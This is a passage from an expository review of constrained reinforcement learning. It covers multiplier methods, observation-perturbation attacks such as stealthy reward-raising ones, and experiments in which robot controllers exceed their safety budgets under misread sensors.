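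On eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, Zhang and colleagues report that their method had the best overall combination of return and cost among the algorithms they tested, including versions with a single multiplier, PID control and an ordinary multiplier network. A version with the quadratic penalty but no regression oscillated more than the full method. When the agent moved faster, the learned multipliers rose in the area around an obstacle, in line with the longer braking distance, and fell inside the obstacle, because a faster agent leaves sooner. The ordinary network gave almost uniformly high multipliers at high speed.

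The convergence proof for ALaM assumes that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent every function exactly. The two-door example showed that returns need not be concave in the policy. For neural-network policies, the evidence for ALaM is therefore mainly experimental.

### How close automatic updates come to the best fixed multiplier

In Spoor and colleagues' experiments with fixed multipliers, the best value depended strongly on the task and the cost limit. On most of their eight tasks, return and cost both fell steadily as the multiplier grew. With a cost limit of 25, the best fixed value was 0.73 when the agent had to push a box and 4.33 when it had to press buttons. In a task where the agent moves to a series of goals, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised the best value from 2.3 to 4.7.

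Plotting return against cost for all 25 multipliers shows how much return a tighter cost limit would sacrifice. When the agent had to circle inside a boundary, the return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then barely changed. For button pressing, the curve was nearly straight. For a one-legged hopping robot, it was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The best achievable curve is always concave, so it cannot become steeper again as the cost rises. Either the robot's training runs in the middle of the range missed better policies, or the networks could not represent them. In that range, choosing at random between a low-cost and a high-cost policy at the start of each episode would have given a higher return at the same average cost.

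In 15 of the 16 settings in the study's March 2026 revision, at least one method kept its average cost within the limit. Among the methods that did, gradient updates had the highest return in seven settings, PI control in six and the best fixed multiplier in two. Automatic updates did at least as well as the best fixed multiplier in most settings, but the margins were often small compared with the variation between seeds. For example, for a running robot with a limit of 25, the three methods' average returns ranged from 2,746 to 2,965, while the standard deviation for gradient updates was 541.

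The best method also changed with the limit. For button pressing, only gradient updates met a limit of 10, but they exceeded a limit of 25, where PI control did best. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every algorithm at several limits, chosen from both steep and flat parts of the curve.

Individual runs can also exceed the limit when the average cost is within it. In the circling task with a limit of 25, gradient updates gave an average cost of 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7 over ten runs, so a run one standard deviation above the average would have a cost of 27.6. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. In this task, the average cost would have to fall to about 17 for such a run to meet the limit, if the spread stayed the same.

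## Why a policy that spends its whole budget is sensitive to observation errors

A policy whose cost exactly equals its budget will violate the constraint if anything raises that cost during deployment. Observation errors can raise it, and predicting when they will requires a model in which the state the agent observes can differ from the true state.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

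Zhang and colleagues, who gave the example of the car with satellite navigation, call their model the state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary $\nu$ and, for each state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of allowed observations. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s$:

$$V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s))\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\Big].$$

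The combination $\pi\circ\nu$ is itself a policy for the original problem. In each true state $s$, it takes the actions that $\pi$ prescribes for $\nu(s)$. If the delivery robot reads every crowded corridor as clear, it behaves exactly like a robot that always drives fast.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary means solving an ordinary MDP. The adversary's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Standard theory then guarantees that some deterministic adversary is the worst from every state at once. Liu and colleagues use the same construction for adversaries that maximise the agent's cost or its reward, and again randomising gives the adversary no advantage.

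The model assumes that the adversary looks only at the current state and faces the same limits at every step. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, object that real disturbances are often linked over time. They therefore limit how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next and let that limit grow during an attack.

### No policy is best from every state

In an ordinary MDP, one deterministic policy is best wherever the agent starts. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that this fails once an adversary controls the observations. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next, and the third state leads back to the first. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving the first state and for each step it stays in the second or third. The adversary may show any state in place of any other. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$.

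| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The entries are returns under the worst adversary. The first policy earns 100 from every state if the observations are correct, but the adversary can make it take the wrong action in every state. The other three policies ignore their observations, so the adversary cannot affect them.

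To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must always stay there, whatever it observes. It then also stays in state 1 forever and earns nothing, whereas choosing its action by coin toss would have earned 50. So no memoryless policy, deterministic or random, is best from all three states.

A best policy does exist if the designer knows the distribution of starting states. Han, Su and colleagues (2022) prove this in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* for finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers teams of agents, with a single agent as a special case. In the three-state example, an agent that starts in state 2 should always stay. One that starts in state 1 does best by staying with probability about 0.9 whatever it observes, which earns about 61.

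The constrained problem fixes the distribution of starting states, because $J_r$ and $J_c$ are averages over it. The lack of a universal policy is therefore less of an obstacle here than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Hidden states and changed dynamics

If the adversary's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP. In the state-adversarial problem, the adversary may choose a different rule for each policy, so one policy has to do well in a family of partially observable problems.

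Memory can help in such problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested this on a small grid with a target and several traps. They computed the agent's policy exactly, and it always reached the target. An adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one square made it run into a trap repeatedly. This weakness cannot have come from a badly behaved neural network, because the policy did not use one. They then held the adversary fixed and computed a new policy with eight internal memory states, which earned almost the full reward. The adversary had no chance to adapt to the new policy, so the result is weak evidence about the worst case with memory.

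Changes in the transition probabilities can alter the trade-off between reward and cost, but observation errors can't, because they only turn the agent's policy into another policy for the same CMDP. For example, if crowds appeared in a quarter of steps instead of half, the delivery robot's policy would earn 0.8 per step instead of 0.6, and its cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. If a policy is optimal, observation errors can never raise its reward and lower its cost at the same time.

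### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues were the first to formally study observation errors in constrained problems. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than $\pi^*$, the best policy within the budget, and they call a problem tempting if it has at least one such policy. Their first lemma is that every tempting policy exceeds the budget, because no policy within the budget can earn more than $\pi^*$.

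Whether a problem is tempting depends on the budget. The delivery robot incurs a cost of 0.5 per step if it always drives fast, so its problem is tempting for any budget below 0.5. With a budget of 0.5 or more, the robot could ignore the cost during training and still stay within it. Liu and colleagues set such cases aside because ordinary reinforcement learning solves them.

The Lagrange multiplier gives the same classification. If $\lambda^*$ exists, it is positive in a tempting problem, because with a multiplier of zero a tempting policy would have the highest Lagrangian. In a problem without temptation, a multiplier of zero is enough.

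### Why the optimal policy spends everything

The second lemma is that in a tempting problem the optimal policy's cost is exactly $d$. Suppose instead that $J_c(\pi^*) < d$, and let $\pi'$ be a tempting policy, whose cost must be above $d$. At the start of each episode, toss a biased coin and follow $\pi'$ for the whole episode with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi^*)},$$

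and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The average cost of this mixture is exactly $d$, so it is feasible. Its average reward is $\alpha J_r(\pi') + (1-\alpha)J_r(\pi^*)$, which is more than $J_r(\pi^*)$. Then $\pi^*$ was not optimal after all.

For example, if the delivery robot always slows down for crowds, mixing in the always-fast policy requires $\alpha = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The result is the rule that drives recklessly in a random fifth of shifts, so the lemma concerns the average over episodes, not any single episode.

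The agent has to remember the result of the coin flip for the whole episode. Liu and colleagues therefore enlarge the policy class by letting a policy take an extra input $o$, which is drawn at random at the start and then stays constant. If the original class already contains every randomised memoryless policy, the enlargement changes nothing, because some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture.

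The lemma can fail for smaller policy classes. The delivery robot's best deterministic policy uses none of the budget, even though the class still contains the always-fast policy, which earns more reward. If a neural network cannot represent the mixture, its best feasible policy may also use less than the full budget.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the enlargement is usually unnecessary, because the achievable pairs of reward and cost normally form a connected set, so some policy has a cost of exactly $d$. But that policy might have a lower reward than one with a lower cost. The argument also requires the highest achievable reward to keep rising with cost up to the budget, which it does in a tempting problem if the curve of reward against cost is concave.

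### Why a higher reward means a broken budget

These lemmas suggest two attacks. The maximum-cost adversary picks observations to maximise $J_c(\pi\circ\nu)$, and the maximum-reward adversary picks them to maximise $J_r(\pi\circ\nu)$. Liu and colleagues prove that the second attack works against an optimal policy, even though it raises the agent's reward. If the perturbation radius is large enough for the adversary to raise the reward above $J_r(\pi^*)$, the perturbed policy is a tempting policy, and every tempting policy exceeds the budget.

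The size of the violation has a lower bound too. The proof of the zero duality gap showed that every policy satisfies $J_r(\pi) \le P^* + \lambda^*(J_c(\pi) - d)$, where $P^*$ is the best feasible reward. Since $\pi\circ\nu$ is a policy, this rearranges to

$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu) - d \ \ge\ \frac{J_r(\pi\circ\nu) - P^*}{\lambda^*}.$$

Each unit of reward above the optimum therefore comes with at least $1/\lambda^*$ units of excess cost. A low multiplier means that tightening the safety constraint reduces reward only a little, so even a small rise in reward implies a large violation.

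A reward proves a violation only if it exceeds $P^*$, the reward of the best feasible policy of any kind. Exceeding the reward of the best feasible network is not enough, because a network with shifted inputs may behave in a way that no setting of its parameters can reproduce, and could then earn more while staying within the budget.

Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the cost and stealthy if it does not lower the reward. They reason that operators can easily watch speed or progress, while a safety cost may be invisible until something collides. They count an increase in reward as stealthy because early deliveries, unlike late ones, usually don't look suspicious. An operator who knew $P^*$ could use the reward to detect a violation, since an average reward above $P^*$ would prove that the agent is breaking its budget, but in practice nobody knows $P^*$ for a realistic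 robot.

### Attacking the delivery robot

The delivery robot's optimal policy is to drive fast whenever the corridor is clear and in a fifth of crowded corridors. Suppose it misreads a crowded corridor as clear with probability $\delta$. It then drives fast through a crowd with probability $\delta + 0.2(1-\delta) = 0.2 + 0.8\delta$. Half of all corridors are crowded, so its cost per step is

$$0.1 + 0.4\,\delta,$$

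and any $\delta$ above zero breaks the limit of 0.1. The reward rises by the same amount, to $0.6 + 0.4\delta$, as the inequality requires when $\lambda^* = 1$.

| Readings | Reward per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1% of crowded corridors read as clear | 0.604 | 0.104 |
| 25% of crowded corridors read as clear | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Every crowded corridor read as clear | 1.0 | 0.5 |
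| Every clear corridor read as crowded | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Every reading reversed | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The maximum-reward adversary hides every crowd and leaves observations of clear corridors unchanged. The robot earns a reward of 1.0 and incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, so its total cost over a 100-step shift is 50 instead of 10.

An adversary that minimises the reward, the usual aim in attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning, instead makes clear corridors look crowded, so the robot slows down when nobody is there. It never hides a real crowd, because that would raise the reward. The robot loses two thirds of its reward, but its cost stays at 0.1. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues on simulated robots, a reward-minimising attack likewise left the average cost within the budget. A robustness test that measures only how far the reward can fall may therefore miss the safety problem.

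Reversing every reading is the hardest attack to notice because the average reward is exactly what the operator expects, even though the cost is as high as the robot can make it.

### Policies with budget to spare

The argument is strongest for an optimal policy in a tempting problem. It is often weaker in practice, because few trained policies are optimal and some designers deliberately keep the expected cost below the budget.

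Suppose the robot drives fast in a fraction $p$ of the corridors it recognises as crowded. With misreadings, its cost is $0.5\,(p + (1-p)\,\delta)$, which stays within the limit as long as

$$\delta \le \frac{0.2 - p}{1 - p}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ the robot can misread 11% of crowds and stay within budget, and at $p = 0$ it can misread 20%. A designer who knows the error rate can avoid losing any reward. With $\delta = 0.1$, setting $p = 0.11$ brings the cost back to 0.1 and the reward back to 0.6, because the errors supply some of the randomness that the optimal policy needs.

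Leaving some of the budget unspent does not help against an adversary that hides every crowd. The cost is then 0.5 for any $p$, because the robot always follows its rule for clear corridors. To stay within budget under arbitrary misreadings, the robot would have to drive fast at most a fifth of the time, whatever it observes, which would lower its reward to 0.2 per step.

If a policy has spare budget, a rise in its reward also doesn't guarantee that it has exceeded the budget. At $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the misreadings raise the robot's reward from 0.55 to 0.595, but its cost is only 0.095. The reward is still below the constrained optimum of 0.6, so the rise doesn't show whether the policy is over budget.

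The policies that Liu and colleagues attacked did not spend their whole budget. With correct observations, the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policies had average costs between 0 and 4.55 per episode across six tasks, each with a limit of 5. The average was 0.16 for a simulated car that must stay within a speed limit. The second lemma does not describe these policies, yet random noise alone raised their average cost above the limit in four of the six tasks.

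The way the tasks count cost probably explains much of this. The car incurs a cost of 1 for each step above its speed limit and another 1 for each step outside the track's boundaries. A car at 99% of the speed limit incurs no cost, but slightly low speed readings can make it exceed the limit in step after step. The reward encourages the policy to operate near these limits, and the policy's average cost does not show how near it is, so unspent budget is a poor measure of the safety margin.

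With several agents, those that still observe correctly may be able to compensate for the others' errors. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) proves that when a team is exactly at its cost limit, small changes in the unaffected agents' actions can offset a small increase in cost, if those actions influence the cost. The result does not show that trained agents will make these changes.

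### Problems without temptation

If no policy earns more than the best feasible one, the maximum-reward attack cannot raise the reward of an agent that follows that policy, but other attacks can still make the agent unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot gets stuck whenever it drives fast into a crowd, and so earns −0.5 instead of 1. No policy then earns more than slowing down for every crowd, which earns 0.5 at zero cost. An adversary that hides every crowd still raises the cost to 0.5, but it also lowers the reward to 0.25, so an operator has a better chance of noticing the attack.

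Only a budget that no policy can exceed removes the problem entirely. If a single step costs at most $C_m$, the discounted total is at most $C_m/(1-\gamma)$, so no policy can violate a limit at least that high. Liu and colleagues give this condition with $C_m$ in place of the discounted total, which is a hundred times too low when $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Errors that average out

Ordinary sensor noise is often equally likely to cause errors in either direction. For the delivery robot, the effects of such errors cancel in the reward but not in the cost. If each reading is wrong with probability $\delta$, whatever the true state, the robot drives fast less often in clear corridors and more often in crowded ones. The reward stays at 0.6, but the cost is again $0.1 + 0.4\delta$, because slowing down in a clear corridor does not reduce the cost.

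Finer readings make noise less harmful. Take the version of the corridor in which the crowd density $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and driving fast costs $x$. The optimal robot drives fast when $x$ is below $\theta = 0.447$, at a cost of $\theta^2/2 = 0.1$. If its density reading has an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, small enough to keep the threshold between 0 and 1, the average cost becomes

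$$\frac{\theta^2 + \sigma^2}{2}.$$

Errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 raise the cost to about 0.102, an excess of less than 2%. An adversary limited to errors of the same size makes every reading 0.1 too low, which raises the cost to 0.15. Halving the size of the errors cuts the excess from noise to a quarter, but the excess from the adversary only to about half.

Noise may lower the cost, for example by making a robot do less of everything, including harm. But the inequality for $\pi\circ\nu$ holds for random errors as well as for those chosen by an adversary. If the policy was optimal and the problem tempting, noise that brings the cost below the budget must also lower the reward by at least $\lambda^*$ for each unit of cost saved.

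## How many violations perturbed observations cause in experiments

In simulation, observation errors of a few hundredths can turn a policy with almost no violations into one that breaks its constraint at nearly every step. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the errors are chosen.

### The robots and their readings

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks, Run and Circle, in the free simulator Bullet-Safety-Gym (Gronauer, 2022). The simulator has four tasks and four robots, and Liu and colleagues used these two tasks with three of the robots. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast down an avenue and incurs a cost for each step outside the avenue's boundaries or above a speed limit. In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving clockwise round a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a safety zone narrower than the circle.

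The robots are a wheeled car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". The state of the robot's body is described by 7 numbers for the car, 17 for the drone and 33 for the ant. The simulator provides the exact values of these numbers, along with any other information the task requires.

Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian policies with PID control of the multiplier and a cost limit of 5 per episode. They used five random seeds per task and ran each trained policy for 50 episodes under each attack. The perturbation radius was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant.

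These radii can be compared with the task limits. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, a 2026 study led from the University of Notre Dame, used the same car and drone tasks, with a speed limit of 1.5 and boundaries 2 units from the centre line in Run and 6 in Circle. If the readings are in the same units, an error of 0.05 is 3.3% of the speed limit, 2.5% of the distance to the Run boundary and 0.8% of the distance to the Circle boundary. The same radius applies to every reading, so it may be a large error for one sensor and a trivial one for another.

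### Five ways to choose the error

All five attacks pick an observation $\tilde{s}$ from the allowed set $B_\epsilon(s)$ around the true state $s$. They differ in how they pick it.

| Attack | Observation that the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Random | A uniform draw from $B_\epsilon(s)$ |
| Action-difference | The $\tilde{s}$ that maximises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$ |
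| Risk-timed | The action-difference choice if $V_c^\pi(s)$ is above a threshold, otherwise $s$ |
| Maximum-cost | The $\tilde{s}$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\big[Q_c^\pi(s,a)\big]$ |
| Maximum-reward | The $\tilde{s}$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\big[Q_r^\pi(s,a)\big]$ |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. These policies draw each action from a normal distribution whose standard deviation $\sigma$ does not depend on the observation. The divergence is then the squared change in the average action divided by $2\sigma^2$, summed over the components of the action. The action-difference attack maximizes this divergence, so it changes the robot's average action as much as it can, whether or not the change is dangerous.

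Liu and colleagues took this attack from ordinary reinforcement learning, where it is good at lowering rewards. They improved it with a risk-timed version, which attacks the robot only in the 10% of states with the highest predicted cost.

The last two attacks use the policy's critics. A critic receives the true state $s$ and the action that the policy chose from the false observation $\tilde{s}$, so it predicts the consequences of that action in the true state. The attacks follow the gradient of this prediction back through the policy to the observation, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per step.

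For the delivery robot, when the perturbation radius allows any misreading, the action-difference attack reverses every reading. An attack that acts only when the corridor is crowded hides the crowds and leaves other readings unchanged. Both attacks raise the cost to 0.5 per step, but only the attack that hides crowds also raises the reward.

### What happened to undefended policies

The table gives the average cost per episode of PPO-Lagrangian policies trained without any defence. The limit was 5 throughout.

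| Task | Steps | No attack | Random | Action-difference | Risk-timed | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
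| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

Both critic-based attacks raised the average cost to at least four times the limit in all six tasks. In Car-Run, the cost of a 200-step episode rose from 0.16 to 184, about 37 times the limit.

The violations in Car-Run were frequent but probably small. The reward in this task is mainly the distance covered, and it rose by only 11%, from 561 to 625. In Gronauer's benchmark, where Car-Run episodes last 500 steps, an unconstrained agent exceeded the speed limit in about 97% of steps and received more than four times the reward of a Lagrangian agent that satisfied the constraint. The attacked car exceeds the limit almost as often as an unconstrained one, but it seems to drive only slightly too fast. The cost function does not reflect this difference, because it assigns the same cost to a step at 1% over the limit as to one at twice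 the limit.

The effect of the action-difference attack varied between tasks. In Car-Circle it cut the reward from 447 to 181 but left the average cost just within the limit, at 4.9. Liu and colleagues explain that a robot doing badly at its task may stay away from dangerous places. On the drone, the attack caused heavy violations, and in Drone-Circle it was the most damaging of the five. The risk-timed version caused a higher cost in only three of the six tasks, though Liu and colleagues consider it more effective.

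The rewards show how noticeable the attacks would be.

| Task | No attack | Action-difference | Maximum-cost | Maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 501 | 625 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 351 | 340 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 692 | 693 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 181 | 248 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 265 | 153 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 178 | 186 | 232 |

The maximum-reward attack raised the reward in four tasks, as the theory of tempting policies predicts. It lowered the reward by 34% in Car-Circle and 83% in Drone-Circle, drops that an operator would surely notice.

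### Why the maximum-cost attack falls short of the maximum

The results show that the practical attacks do not reach the true maxima. In Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack caused a cost of 121, while the maximum-cost attack caused only 66. Both attacks choose from the same set of observations, so the worst possible cost is at least 121. In Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack lowered the reward from 707, although it could have kept that reward by leaving every observation unchanged.

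One reason is that the attacks are greedy. The critic $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ predicts the cost of taking action $a$ once and then following the policy with correct observations. Suppose a robot stands two steps from a ledge and steps back whenever it sees that it has moved closer. A single wrong step incurs no cost because the robot corrects it, so an attack guided by the critic has no basis for choosing that step. An adversary that planned ahead would cause two wrong steps in a row and bring the robot to the ledge.

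But the attack's greedy choices cannot explain the loss of reward in Drone-Circle. By the policy improvement theorem, applied to the adversary, if the critic is exact and the search always finds an observation at least as good as the true one, then the attacked policy's discounted reward is at least as high as the original's from every state. So either the critic must have been inaccurate or the gradient search must have failed. An inaccurate critic is plausible, because it was trained on the behaviour of the unattacked policy, which includes few of the situations that an attack creates.

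Liu and colleagues also suspect that the attacks depend heavily on the quality of the critics. They tried objectives that mix the reward and cost critics' predictions. In Car-Circle, giving the reward critic a quarter of the weight produced an average cost of 85, compared with 39 for the cost critic alone. This suggests that the cost critic was the weaker of the two.

A stronger attack would use reinforcement learning to plan ahead. In work on ordinary rewards, Zhang and colleagues hold the victim fixed and train a second neural network to choose the victim's observations. Liu and colleagues did not include such an adversary, so their figures are lower bounds on the damage possible at each radius. Xu and colleagues report an average cost of about 75 for undefended PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks with a ball-shaped robot, under a trained attack whose perturbations are linked over time.

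### Other training algorithms

Three other constrained algorithms share PPO-Lagrangian's weakness. Liu and colleagues attacked them on the two car tasks, again with a radius of 0.05. FOCOPS learns only from fresh data, as PPO does. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO also reuse stored experience, and CVPO doesn't use policy gradients. The ranges for SAC-Lagrangian cover four settings of its bonus for randomness.

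| Algorithm | Circle: no attack | Circle: maximum-cost | Circle: maximum-reward | Run: no attack | Run: maximum-cost | Run: maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 39 | 89 | 0.2 | 184 | 184 |
| FOCOPS | 0.0 | 31 | 49 | 0.0 | 27 | 25 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.9–5.2 | 66–113 | 35–54 | 0.0–0.5 | 42–168 | 15–159 |
| CVPO | 0.0 | about 97 | 52 | 0.0 | 23 | 14 |

Every policy exceeded the cost limit under both attacks. More randomness did not protect SAC-Lagrangian, and the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus had the highest cost under the maximum-cost attack in both tasks.

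In Circle, the maximum-reward attack did more harm than the maximum-cost attack to the two algorithms that use only fresh data, but less harm to the other two. Differences in critic quality may explain this. PPO does not need the kind of critics these attacks use, so Liu and colleagues had to train them separately, whereas algorithms that reuse stored experience normally depend on such critics.

The large differences in Run probably depend more on how close each policy drives to the speed limit. The Notre Dame team tested this with their own FOCOPS policies, which drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian car and earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853. The FOCOPS policies had zero cost under attack at radii up to 0.10, even when the attack used the policy's own gradients. At a radius of 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. But driving more slowly doesn't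 always prevent violations. The FOCOPS policies of Liu and colleagues also drove more slowly than their PPO-Lagrangian policies and still had a cost of 27 at a radius of 0.05.

### An attack without access to the network

The attacks above require access to the victim's network, and the critic-based ones also require access to its critics. An attacker trying to tamper with a deployed robot would rarely have either. The Notre Dame team studied how much damage an attacker could do without them.

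The attacker cannot query the victim or see the true safety costs. It learns from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and from practice in an environment with the same task. It uses this data to build models of what the robot avoids, how the robot acts and how the environment responds, and chooses the perturbations with these models.

"Black box" describes only the attacker's knowledge of the controller. While the robot is running, the attacker must still be able to read every observation and alter it before the policy receives it. This is hard to do in practice and requires having already broken into the robot.

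The team tested one PPO-Lagrangian policy in each of five environments. Liu and colleagues had released four of the policies, and the fifth drives a car in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a speed limit of 10 km/h. The team used three radii per environment, for a total of 15 conditions, and ran 50 episodes in each condition.

| Environment | Radii | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest radius | Cost at largest radius |
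|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
| Car-Run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
| Drone-Run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 256.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.2 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 11.9 |

Episodes lasted up to 300 steps in the first four environments and 1,001 in MetaDrive. In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused a higher cost than every baseline with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also did more harm than both critic-based attacks.

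The first of these results is weaker than it seems, because the only baselines with the same access were random perturbations. The attack did worse than these baselines in Car-Run at the smallest radius and in Drone-Run at the two smaller radii. In Drone-Run at a radius of 0.10, it caused a cost of 66, while random noise caused about 129. Lack of access to the critics also makes the attack much weaker in some tasks. In Car-Run at a radius of 0.05, the black-box attack raised the cost to only 1.9, while the maximum-cost attack of Liu and colleagues made the car exceed the limit almost all the time.

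A larger test used independently trained policies, again with three radii each. The attack beat random noise in 19 of 33 conditions when the recordings came from the victim, and in 25 of 33 when they came from a different policy for the same task. The attacker therefore does not need recordings of the target robot, and keeping them secret gives little protection if others have published similar ones.

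Total cost can understate how bad an attack is when episodes end early, because no further cost accumulates. In Drone-Circle, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26, but it also increased the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. Early endings may also explain why the critic-based attacks of Liu and colleagues look comparatively mild in Drone-Circle, although the reward fell by around 80%.

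In MetaDrive, the return under attack stayed between 247 and 256, close to the normal 256.5, so an operator watching only the return would have noticed little wrong. The Notre Dame team cites Drone-Run as a second case in which reward hides the damage, because the return rose from 829 to 964 as the attack radius grew. However, the team reports a normal return of 1,137 for the same policy, so even the strongest attack reduced the return by 15%.

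### A test on a physical robot

The team then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its PPO-Lagrangian policy, trained on the robot itself, takes 130 numbers as input. A neural network compresses the camera image into 128 of them, and the other two are the measured speed and turning rate. The attacker could change each number by up to 0.1.

Each run lasted up to 300 steps. The cost was the percentage of steps in which the robot drove or turned too fast, plus the steps it missed by leaving the track.

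| Perturbation | Segments that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Random | 0 of 5 | 8% |
| Action-difference, without the victim's network | 10 of 25 | 31–35% |
| Black-box attack | 17 of 19 | 65% |
| Maximum-cost, with the victim's critic | 3 of 10 | 23% |
| Action-difference, with the victim's network | 5 of 5 | 84% |

The fourth row is the main result, and its difference from random noise is far too large to be due to chance. Half of the attacked segments ended within about 93 steps, so much of the 65% consists of steps that the robot never drove. The number of exits is therefore the clearer measure.

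The maximum-cost attack did worse than two attacks that had no access to the victim. Within the allowed radius, the critic's predictions hardly changed, and following its gradient mainly made the robot slow down. A poor estimate of cost again limited an attack aimed directly at cost. This version of the attack used a different kind of critic from Liu and colleagues' version because the policy lacked the kind their attack requires.

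The test used one robot, one policy and one track, in four sessions over two days. The team did not alternate attacked and normal runs, but each session ended with a normal run, so a gradual fault in the robot is an unlikely explanation for the results.

### Random errors compared with chosen ones

Most robots will never face an attacker, so the results for random noise matter more for everyday use. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, noise alone often pushed the cost over the limit, but it did much less harm than the worst attack. Noise caused 9% as much cost as the worst attack of the same maximum size in Car-Run, and only 2% as much in Ant-Run. Of the six tasks, only Drone-Run, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle had a ratio above 25%.

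Liu and colleagues also published videos in which the car in Car-Circle stays within its boundaries under random noise. The videos make the car look safer than it was, since its average cost under this noise was 29.6, almost six times the limit.

A simple calculation shows why chosen errors do more harm, and why the gap grows with the number of sensors. Suppose an action responds equally strongly, with sensitivity $g$, to each of $n$ readings. If every error pushes in the same direction, the action changes by $n\epsilon g$. Independent errors drawn evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ partly cancel, and the typical change is $\epsilon g\sqrt{n/3}$. The ratio of the two is

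$$\frac{\epsilon g \sqrt{n/3}}{n\epsilon g} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3n}},$$

which is 22% for the car's 7 numbers, 14% for the drone's 17, 10% for the ant's 33 and 5% for the physical robot's 130. Real networks are not linear, and a violation may need only a small change in the action. But the pattern fits the ant, which noise barely affected in either task, and the physical robot, which never left the track under random errors. Doubling the radius to 0.2 did not change that. In nine more segments with random errors the robot stayed on the track, while an attack with access to the policy's gradients drove it off in nine out of nine.

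Noise also changes direction from one step to the next, so its effects partly cancel over time. Many real sensor faults do not. A speed sensor that always reads 3% low pushes the car the same way at every step, as an attack would, though in only one reading. Neither study reports a test with a constant error of this kind. The closest evidence is a comparison in which the Notre Dame team scrambled the safety information in their attack, so that it pushed the robot systematically towards nothing in particular. At a radius of 0.10 with access to the policy's gradients, the average costs were:

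| Perturbation | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 39 | 34 | 12 | 129 |
| Scrambled attack | 53 | 50 | 15 | 84 |
| Full attack | 101 | 70 | 69 | 267 |

In three of the four tasks, a systematic perturbation that used no safety information did somewhat more harm than noise. All four policies exceeded their limit of 5 under noise alone. At this radius, a speed reading could be off by up to 7% of the speed limit, which is a large but plausible error for a speed sensor.

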